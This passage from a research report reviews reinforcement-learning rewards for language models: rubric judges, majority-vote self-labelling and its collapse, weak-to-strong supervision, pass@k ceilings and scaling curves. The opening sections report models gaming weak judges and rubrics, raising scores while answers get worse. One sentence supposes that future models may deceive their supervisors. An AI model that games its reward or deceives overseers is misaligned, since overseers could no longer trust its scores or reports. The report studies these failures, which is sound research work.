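The figure that rose from 39% to 65% is a share of new credits, not a count, so the rise could partly mean that the model was running out of real improvements. But HealthBench, a separate test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, also points to real harm. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

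Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out. In the rest, it accepted a loose match, such as a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

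There is also a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the test measures how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely tracked the panel's scores in all four runs. With the weak judge, it stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

### When the judge follows the rubric correctly

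A strong judge did not prevent the drop in quality. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, the same models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. Training had raised the completeness score by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

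Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause was the rubrics' choice of criteria. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or type of formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria that require the response to be correct or to avoid something. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

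This explanation is based on correlations. The researchers did not test it by rewriting the rubrics, and they trained only one model per setting. They measured the panel's agreement with human experts on single criteria, so the panel's judgments of whole answers could be biased, for example towards shorter ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it changes how the criteria are combined but keeps their wording. In one example, a model trained on a medical rubric writes 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911. A weighted sum lets minor points compensate for such a failure. Suppose immediate advice to call an ambulance is worth 5 points and ten pieces of background information are worth 1 point each. An answer that gives all the background but doesn't advise calling an ambulance scores 10 out of 15, while an answer that only says to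 call an ambulance scores 5.

As in the Scale AI experiments, training on a weighted sum of the rubric's criteria raised the rubric score but made answers worse than the untrained model's, this time judged by physicians' criteria that the training had not used. Grouping the rubric's criteria and giving credit only when an answer met all those in a group recovered a third of the loss, so how the criteria are combined can explain only part of it. Making the answers shorter recovered almost none of the loss, so length was probably not the main problem.

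Gupta and Joshi also report that models trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writers had one. In another study they report, leaving out rubric criteria lowered scores gradually, while reversing them cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. They compare this to random errors, where a weak signal still helps as long as Youden's index stays above zero.

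When a reference answer exists but no program can compare answers with it, the training program can, instead of using a judge, base the reward on the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. In one test on general questions, this kind of reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for an LLM judge. However, the reward may be too low for a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

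### Letting the model vote

A model can also generate its own labels. *TTRL* (2025) introduced this method for reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. A program must be able to compare the final answers, but nobody has to know which one is right.

Training on the test questions without their answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some of this gain may not reflect better mathematical ability, since random rewards also raise this model's scores on older tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gains little from random rewards, improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

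At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because a wrong attempt correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it doesn't match the label, even if the label is also wrong. Suppose that 9 of 100 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and the other 87 give wrong answers that are all different. The answer shared by the 9 attempts wins the vote and becomes the label. Those 9 are wrongly rewarded and the 4 right attempts wrongly get 0, but the other 87 correctly get 0.

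The example shows that this "lucky hit", which *TTRL* gives as the main reason the method works on hard questions, is not enough. The 9 attempts that match the wrong label have an advantage of +3.18, and all the others, including the correct ones, have −0.31, so the update pushes the model towards a wrong answer even though 87% of the rewards are correct. On an exam where the model succeeds 12.9% of the time, a verifier that rejected everything would also be right about 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it.

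The useful signal must come from elsewhere, most obviously from the questions whose labels are right. What the model learns from those questions can carry over to others. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that even training on wrong labels can improve a model's performance on other problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model never learned the right answers to those problems, but it improved on AIME 2024 and another competition test.

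### Why long runs collapse

He and colleagues also analysed what happens when training rewards the majority answer again and again. If training fully optimised each round's reward, with a KL penalty of weight β, the share of attempts giving the majority answer would change as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(1/β)

Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its share of the votes approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong. If every problem were independent, the model's final accuracy would equal the initial accuracy of its majority answers. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a popular wrong answer gains votes this way over successive rounds. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper's finding that the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

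What a model learns from one problem affects its answers to others, which helps at first but does harm in longer runs. In one *TTRL* run, the trained model's average score ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, majority votes initially worked as well as correct labels, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the training settings only postponed the collapse, which came after about 1,000 steps in the most stable run. Other rewards based on the model's confidence also failed, sometimes because the model learned to write very short or repetitive answers.

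In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that wrong votes caused the instability. Performance stayed stable when they removed the questions whose votes gave wrong labels. When they kept those questions, the labels became less accurate as the model changed, which made later labels even less accurate.

The number of problems also affects whether the model collapses. In 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it with 512 or more. They suggest that the model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much overall. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. Some changes to the weights affect all answers in the same way, for example by making one format or value more likely. Votes on every problem reinforce these shared changes, while only one problem's votes reinforce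 a change specific to that problem. In a small network, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it made the network collapse again. The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse.

A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models together stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Their average pass rate nevertheless stayed level or rose because they became more reliable on problems they could already solve.

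### How much a little outside checking restores

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a majority-vote label can be wrong. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer, or the most common answer may itself be wrong. Sampling more answers reduces the first problem but does not correct the second.

An outside check can remove some of the wrong labels. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model votes on an answer, which is rewarded only if a program can prove it in the formal language Lean. If the proof fails, the method discards the vote and uses a fallback reward that averages zero. Gupta and Joshi report an average score of 35.40 across nine benchmarks for one model, compared with 35.56 for training on correct answers. Only about 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were right, partly because a program first has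 to translate each question and answer into Lean.

A few correct labels can also help, depending on which problems are labeled. When Wang and colleagues obtained labels for 20% of the problems, choosing the problems at random did not prevent collapse. Collapse was prevented by choosing the problems where the correct label would change the advantages most, but this requires knowing the labels in advance. Their practical method therefore trains a small classifier to predict which labels will matter, and it came much closer to the results of full supervision.

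*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,000 labelled problems with 3,000 unlabelled ones. It used an unlabelled problem only if its pass rate, measured against the majority answer, changed during training in the same way as those of the labelled problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average of 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for the best method without labels, which used 45,000 problems. Most of the 42.6% came from the labelled problems, which gave 39.4% on their own. Adding unlabelled problems without selecting them raised that 39.4% by only 0.6 points.

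Even a poor check can be useful if it doesn't alone decide which attempts count. The tool-verification study took a vote among the model's attempts and gave more weight to those supported by a check with outside tools. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the attempts that the check approved were correct. The weighted vote still beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every attempt that failed the check made results worse.

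*RESTRAIN* (2025) suggests that outside checking may not always be necessary. Its method weights every answer by how common it is, instead of rewarding only the most common one. Training stayed stable, and in one setting the model scored 51.0%, 0.4 points below a model trained on correct labels. Gupta and Joshi count RESTRAIN among several methods that delay collapse but cannot correct a consistently wrong consensus.

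How well a model learns from poor rewards also depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with few problems, noisy rewards or self-generated rewards. In successful runs, the training reward rose slowly and accuracy on other problems rose with it. When the reward quickly reached its maximum, the model had mostly memorised the training data. A small Llama model failed in all three settings, but succeeded in all of them after further pre-training on relevant text and fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning.

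### Whether a weak supervisor limits a stronger model

The person grading a research proposal may have less expertise in the subject than the model that wrote it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with a setup they called weak-to-strong generalisation. In this setup, described in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a small language model stands in for a human supervisor, and a large one stands in for a model more capable than people. The large model trains on the small one's labels. Researchers then compare it with the small model and with a copy of the large model trained on correct labels.

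As with a faulty verifier, the effect of a teacher's mistakes depends a lot on whether they have a pattern. A student can outperform a teacher that makes random mistakes, because it can reproduce them only by memorising each one. If the teacher is instead wrong whenever an answer sounds confident, its mistakes follow a rule, and a more capable student may learn that rule better.

Later work has questioned how much the early experiments show. Some theoretical analyses find that training on a weak model's outputs can make a strong model worse, so researchers had the strong model improve the labels first. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong model to determine when the weak labels are needed. It acknowledges as a limitation that its two models differed only in size, while future models may also differ from their supervisors in reasoning and planning, and may deceive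 them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* applies the method to reward models and warns that gains on familiar kinds of preference may not carry over to others.

Reinforcement learning gives the student more opportunity to exploit its supervisor, because the student produces the work that the supervisor grades. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with students of 14 and 32 billion weights, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a larger student did not overcome the weak judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which training levelled off at a reward of 0.704 with a verifier of 4 billion weights and 0.871 with one of 30 billion. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved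 it.

These results do not establish a general limit. In the voting experiments, models became more accurate than their own initial labels, and a check that was usually wrong still improved the vote. A weak supervisor seems to hold back a stronger model mainly when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn. Researchers can measure this only on tasks for which they have labels better than the supervisor's, and they would have no such labels for a research proposal that nobody can understand.

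## Whether reward training goes beyond what the base model could do

Reward training can raise a model's score without enabling it to solve any problem it never solved before. In April 2025, a group led from Tsinghua University argued that current reward training only does this, even when the rewards are accurate. Other studies have since found trained models that solve problems their base models fail hundreds of times in a row. The clearest cases come from artificial tasks, and one of the largest gains depended on solutions written by another model. Whether reward training enables a model to solve new problems seems to depend more on the task and the model's earlier training than on errors in the reward.

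### The argument for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the case for a ceiling. This is the Tsinghua study that Patel raised with Douglas. Its argument has four steps:

1. Reward training only changes how often a model produces outputs that it can already produce.
2. The share of problems that a base model solves at least once in many attempts (pass@k at a large k) shows what it can already produce.
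3. With that many attempts, trained models solve no more problems than their base models, and often fewer.
4. The training therefore taught no new skill.

Reward training seems limited to outputs the model can already produce, because the model learns only from its own attempts and would never make an attempt with a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Douglas had pointed to programs that learned to play Go better than any human. Yue and colleagues reply that a Go program has far fewer possible moves, so it can start from random play and still find rewards. A language model that started from random outputs would almost never get a reward, so it needs the habits it learned in pre-training, and those habits keep its attempts close to what it already does.

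To test the argument, the team mostly compared models that others had trained and released. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with a version trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers. On six tests, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The team saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

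They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

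The average pass rate can rise while the number of solvable problems falls because the two depend on different problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The average pass rate rises from 10.5% to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 23%.

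Even in this study, the trained models did not always lose to the base model. On MATH-500, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all solved slightly more problems in 256 attempts than the base model did. On the new competition problems, three of the six matched or slightly beat it. None of these gains exceeded 1.2 points, while the gains with a single attempt reached 41 points.

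Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1, and it scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. A model of this size can therefore gain skills its base version does not show if it learns from something other than its own attempts, so limited capacity does not explain the ceiling.

### What hundreds of attempts can show

Pass@k at a large k can overstate what a model is able to solve, because it counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 23% of the questions right within 256 tries (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶). Within 1,024 tries, the number Yue and colleagues used for their AIME curves, it would get about 64% right, or 19 of the 30 questions.

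These figures don't estimate how often models are right by chance, because models don't guess evenly among possible answers. But a model that makes many different mistakes will reach the right number by accident more often than one that keeps making the same mistake. Reward training tends to make outputs less varied, so part of the base models' lead could come from their more varied errors.

To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest questions. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 questions that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Of the remaining questions, the base model solved seven very rarely, and it had valid reasoning for five of the six that the researchers could judge. The trained model solved six very rarely and had valid reasoning for four. Lucky guesses therefore cannot explain most of the base model's rare successes,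 but its lead over the trained model on these questions is only one problem.

Readers could also disagree about what counts as valid reasoning. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct answers a question about what the 900 residents of a town own. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its final answer, 73, is right. A reader could reasonably accept the solution because the method is sound, but a strict grader would not.

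The programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. On one range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Chance can also produce a long run of failures on a problem that a model is able to solve, so small differences on small tests are weak evidence. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (July 2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of reward training. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scored 2.1 points higher. With 64 attempts, its score fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and Verma concludes that reward training "sharpens" a model and does not expand its abilities. But the test had 30 problems, so the model went from solving 20 to solving 19. The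 trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, which is more useful evidence and agrees with Yue and colleagues. Verma calls the result decisive for the set-up used in the book, but not a general law.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching it

Even if every rare success is real, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may not have the skill to solve it. A user without an answer key can't tell the one correct attempt from the 255 wrong ones. Reward training has an answer key, so it can learn from a rare success. Pass@256 is therefore a better guide to the problems on which reward training can get started than to what the model can usefully do.

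Training elicits a skill if the base model can already show it when given the right prompt, a few examples or a modest number of attempts, and teaches a skill if none of these would bring it out. The difference is one of degree, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Saying that a base model can already solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

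A longer version of the ten-step problem from earlier shows where the argument for a ceiling is weakest. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts, and would need roughly 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Now suppose training on shorter problems, where the model does succeed, raises its reliability to 90% per step. It will then solve the 20-step problem in about 12% of its attempts, even though it never produced a correct solution to such a problem during training.

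Every update in this example changed the probabilities of outputs that the model could already produce. The updates also changed its behaviour on other problems, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. The argument for a ceiling omits this effect because it treats each problem separately. Even if reward training only changes the probabilities of existing outputs, it could still enable the model to solve problems that it previously could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

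Whether that counts as teaching depends on what a skill is. If each step is a separate skill, training added nothing new, because the base model could already do every step. By the measure Yue and colleagues chose, though, the trained model has gone past the base model's limit. Experiments can at least settle whether training takes a model past that limit.

### Combining known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task in which they controlled what the model knew beforehand. They wrote 25 small functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One collapses repeated letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and another puts marks around each letter. Applying the first and then the second to "aab" gives "«a»«b»". The model had to work out the results without running any code.

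Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned what each function does on its own. In the second, the researchers gave it only the functions' names and compared several kinds of training. They tested each version on combinations of functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
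| Rewards, on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of its own correct solutions, on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Rewards, on pairs | 64% | 27% |

When the second stage trained on a mix of single functions and pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, neither of which the model had practised. On combinations of five, it led the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. On single functions and pairs, which the first-stage model could already solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as in their study.

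Part of what the model learned also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles before reward training on pairs of string functions and 35% after. A model with the same training on strings but no Countdown basics failed completely.

Some of the gain may be recovered ability rather than new ability. Before the second stage, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its responses to three-function problems, for instance by working out just one of the functions. After reward training on pairs, it never did so, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. Llama must have seen many nested functions in its pre-training code. The first stage contained only single functions, so it may have taught the model to ignore nesting,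 and the rewards may have partly undone this. Yuan and colleagues also caution that real reasoning rarely divides so neatly into known parts.

### Longer training and help at the limit

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, makes the most direct claim that more training takes a model beyond what its base model could do. Its title says that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Verma describes its recipe as more training steps, a wide variety of tasks and regular resets of the reference model. Each reset replaces the KL penalty's reference copy with the current model, which lets training move further from the starting point. Because the recipe changes all three things at once, a gain would not show that longer training alone was responsible. Verma cancelled a long run of his own because of his result with 30 problems, so he did not test the claim.

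Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead concentrated on problems at the limit of what the model could solve. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. In each round, a teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model being trained solved very rarely or never. The team trained the model on those solutions, then with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough that it could solve. They ran three rounds with each of five models.

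On three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. With ordinary reward training, it fell by 0.5 percentage points. In total across the five models, the base models left 538 problems unsolved. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

These results are weaker evidence against the ceiling than they look, because the method also uses a teacher's solutions, which Yue and colleagues had already found can take a model past its limit. The study compares the full method with ordinary reward training but not with the teacher's solutions alone, so it does not show how much the rewards added. The base models would probably also have solved some of the 226 problems if given another 256 attempts. The figures are also inconsistent for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,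 which left 53 problems unsolved according to the test scores but 86 according to the count of unsolved problems.

The starting scores may also understate what the models could already do. One of the five models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first attempt. A similar model scored 65.6% in Chen and colleagues' experiments on random rewards. Something in the set-up, such as the answer format or a length limit, may have lowered the starting scores, and training may have removed that obstacle.

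Ordinary reward training changed scores by an average of −0.5 points, but its effects also varied widely between models. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% with 256 attempts, more than the curriculum did. The same kind of training lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

### Agents that use tools

A model that solves a problem through several rounds of searching or running code can use what it finds in one round to choose its next action. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool. They trained the model with GRPO on 200 questions that required two searches. In half of them, the second search depended on the result of the first. For example, the model must identify a film's director before it can search for the director's nationality.

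The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Type of question | Untrained | Imitation of expert searches | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the untrained and reward-trained models did about equally well with one attempt, and the trained model's lead widened with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made more questions solvable. But the trained model gained only five questions and lost one, and if training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. The reward-trained model solved nine questions that the imitating model missed and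 missed only one that the imitating model solved, although both had trained on the same 200 questions.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lead on a wider range of tasks, including programming over several turns, querying databases, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

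The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes, but not at choosing individual actions in general. When the researchers put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in FrozenLake. When they inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better next choice in about two thirds of cases, and it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. With few turns allowed, the trained model's advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed, presumably because there was no time to recover.

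These results resemble the 20-step example. The base model can already produce each action, but it rarely produces enough good ones in sequence. On command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that the base model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own. But the trained model's whole successful runs were around 10⁹⁹ times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, because the base model could succeed with different wording, but it shows how small differences in probability multiply over a long attempt.

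The same arithmetic weakens another piece of evidence for the ceiling. Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. It predicted them about as well as its own more typical solutions, which the researchers took as a sign that it could have written them. But their measure, perplexity, averages over tokens. If a trained model makes each of 1,000 tokens 5% more likely than the base model does, the perplexity hardly changes, but the whole solution becomes about 10²¹ times as likely.

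### Two attempts to reconcile the results

In December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue proposed in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that each side was right, but about different tasks. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the Tsinghua study.) They pre-trained small models, with 100 million weights, on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They therefore knew exactly what the models had seen, which nobody outside the companies knows about Qwen or Llama. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths. In the tests, a solution counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky final answer earned no credit.

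On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved the score with one attempt but never the score with 128 attempts. On longer problems, it could improve both. The best results came from training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. This training also helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. In the best case, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose by 42 percentage points.

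The researchers conclude that reward training extends a model's abilities under two conditions. Pre-training must have included little enough of the task to leave room for improvement, and the training problems must lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The string functions meet both conditions, but competition mathematics fails the first for many models because their pre-training included so much of it.

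Pre-training can also include too little of a task for reward training to build on. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pre-training data consisted of the simplest problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, where the same arithmetic applies. When these problems made up none or 0.1% of the data, reward training did not carry the models' skills over to the new setting. With 1%, it did, even for problems that took 20 operations.

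In June 2026, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues offered a different explanation in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion weights and applied several kinds of training to copies saved along the way. When they used reinforcement learning directly on a base model, it solved more school-level word problems both with one attempt and with 32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions and then used rewards, its score with one attempt rose but its score with 32 fell. They conclude that rewards narrow a model's range only after supervised fine-tuning has already made its attempts less varied.

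This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues trained their mathematics models directly from base models, without supervised fine-tuning, and still found the narrowing. The two results might fit together if Qwen2.5's pre-training data already included many worked solutions, which could have the same effect as fine-tuning. The number of attempts may also explain the difference, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and many of the crossovers in the Tsinghua study came later. A very weak base model also leaves more room for improvement. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, Bansal and colleagues' model solved only about 2% of the word problems on the first attempt, and reward training raised this to about 18%. The reported scores leave out failed training runs for some of the earliest copies.

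Their other experiments support the importance of pre-training. On competition problems, rewards helped the small model much less. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to its pre-training substantially increased the later gains from rewards. Making the model four times as big raised its scores but did not increase its gains from rewards.

### How much the signal explains

Zhu and Kang found that verifier errors can narrow what a model solves, but such errors are unlikely to be the main cause of the ceiling. The main experiments that found the ceiling used answer keys and unit tests, which are about as accurate as training signals get. These experiments also count against Douglas's claim that a clean signal is enough, if "clean" means only "accurate".

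Sparsity explains more, because with a pass-or-fail reward the model learns only from problems it can already solve sometimes. When Sun and colleagues began training with partial credit on their programming puzzles, a model that had failed every puzzle in 128 attempts went on to solve nearly all of them. That result is hard to explain if the base model sets a fixed limit on what training can achieve. It is also hard to separate from the choice of task, because how sparse a reward is depends on what the particular model can do. Easier problems of the right kind can give a model its first successes without a change to the verifier, as training on pairs of functions did.

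The number of solvable problems also declines because training rewards a higher average pass rate, which does not fall when a model loses a rare solution as long as gains elsewhere make up for it. Even a perfectly accurate signal can therefore fail to preserve the model's rarer approaches. In the Tsinghua study, making the trained model's output as random as the base model's recovered only part of the loss, so a lack of variety at test time does not fully explain the decline.

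Computing power is the hardest factor to judge. Douglas doubted that the Tsinghua experiments had used enough of it, and the team's longest run made about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The number of solvable problems was still falling when the run ended, so there is no sign in it that more steps of the same kind would have helped. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

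The remaining factors are pre-training and the choice of tasks, and the strongest evidence for them comes from controlled experiments. Zhang and colleagues kept the algorithm and the accuracy of the reward the same, and changed only the training problems or the pre-training data. Those changes were enough to determine whether the model went beyond its starting abilities. However, their models were more than a thousand times smaller than the largest ones in use, and every problem was arithmetic. No one has run a comparable experiment on a large model, because it would require pre-training several on different data just to see how each responds to rewards.

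## Whether gains level off as reward training is scaled up

Gains from reward training can become very slow without being near a limit. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 percentage points to a model's score, each further point takes more computation than the last, but the score keeps rising until it approaches 100%. If the first tenfold increase adds 10 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 20 points. Researchers have fitted both kinds of curve to the training of language models, but the two are hard to tell apart in training runs of the length most researchers can afford. The largest study found that the limit depended on the training method and the model, but it did not vary the accuracy of the rewards.

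### Estimating a limit from an unfinished run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a run with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at the top:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation spent on reward training, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the upper limit. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. To estimate the limit, the researchers measure the pass rate at intervals and fit A, B and C_mid to the measurements.

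Scores from early in a training run can't be used to distinguish a low limit that is close from a high limit that is far off. Suppose that a model starts at 20%, its limit is 60%, B is 2, and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one GPU, the type of chip used for training). It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 30,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. A second model also starts at 20% and has a B of 2, but its limit is 100% and its C_mid is 14,142 GPU-hours. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first model is at 21.54% and the second is at 21.57%, a difference too small to detect in practice. After 20,000 GPU-hours, they are at 52% and 73%.

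Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore argue that nobody can identify the limit reliably until a run begins to flatten. Most of their runs were too short to reach that point, so they fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the sigmoid and the straight line both fit its training runs almost perfectly. A close fit is thus poor evidence that the sigmoid's limit is real. In mathematics, forecasts were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

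Khatri and colleagues have better evidence than most, because they tested their forecasts on very long runs. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held back. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This supports forecasts over a doubling of computation, but A is the pass rate the curve predicts for an infinitely long run. Three repeats of a shorter run gave values of A that varied by about 0.02.

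The choice of score also affects whether progress seems to level off. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually even if the model keeps improving. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, so they ran simulated tournaments between the trained players and calculated Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in computation, and the trend held for runs up to 100 times as large as those used to fit it. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a lead of that size wins nearly 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every environment has such a scaling law, because in Craftax the best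 network size did not always grow with computation. They connect this to ray interference, the effect that also made easy mathematics problems hold back progress on hard ones.

### What moved the limit

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods. The table gives their main findings.

| Change | Effect on the fitted limit | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
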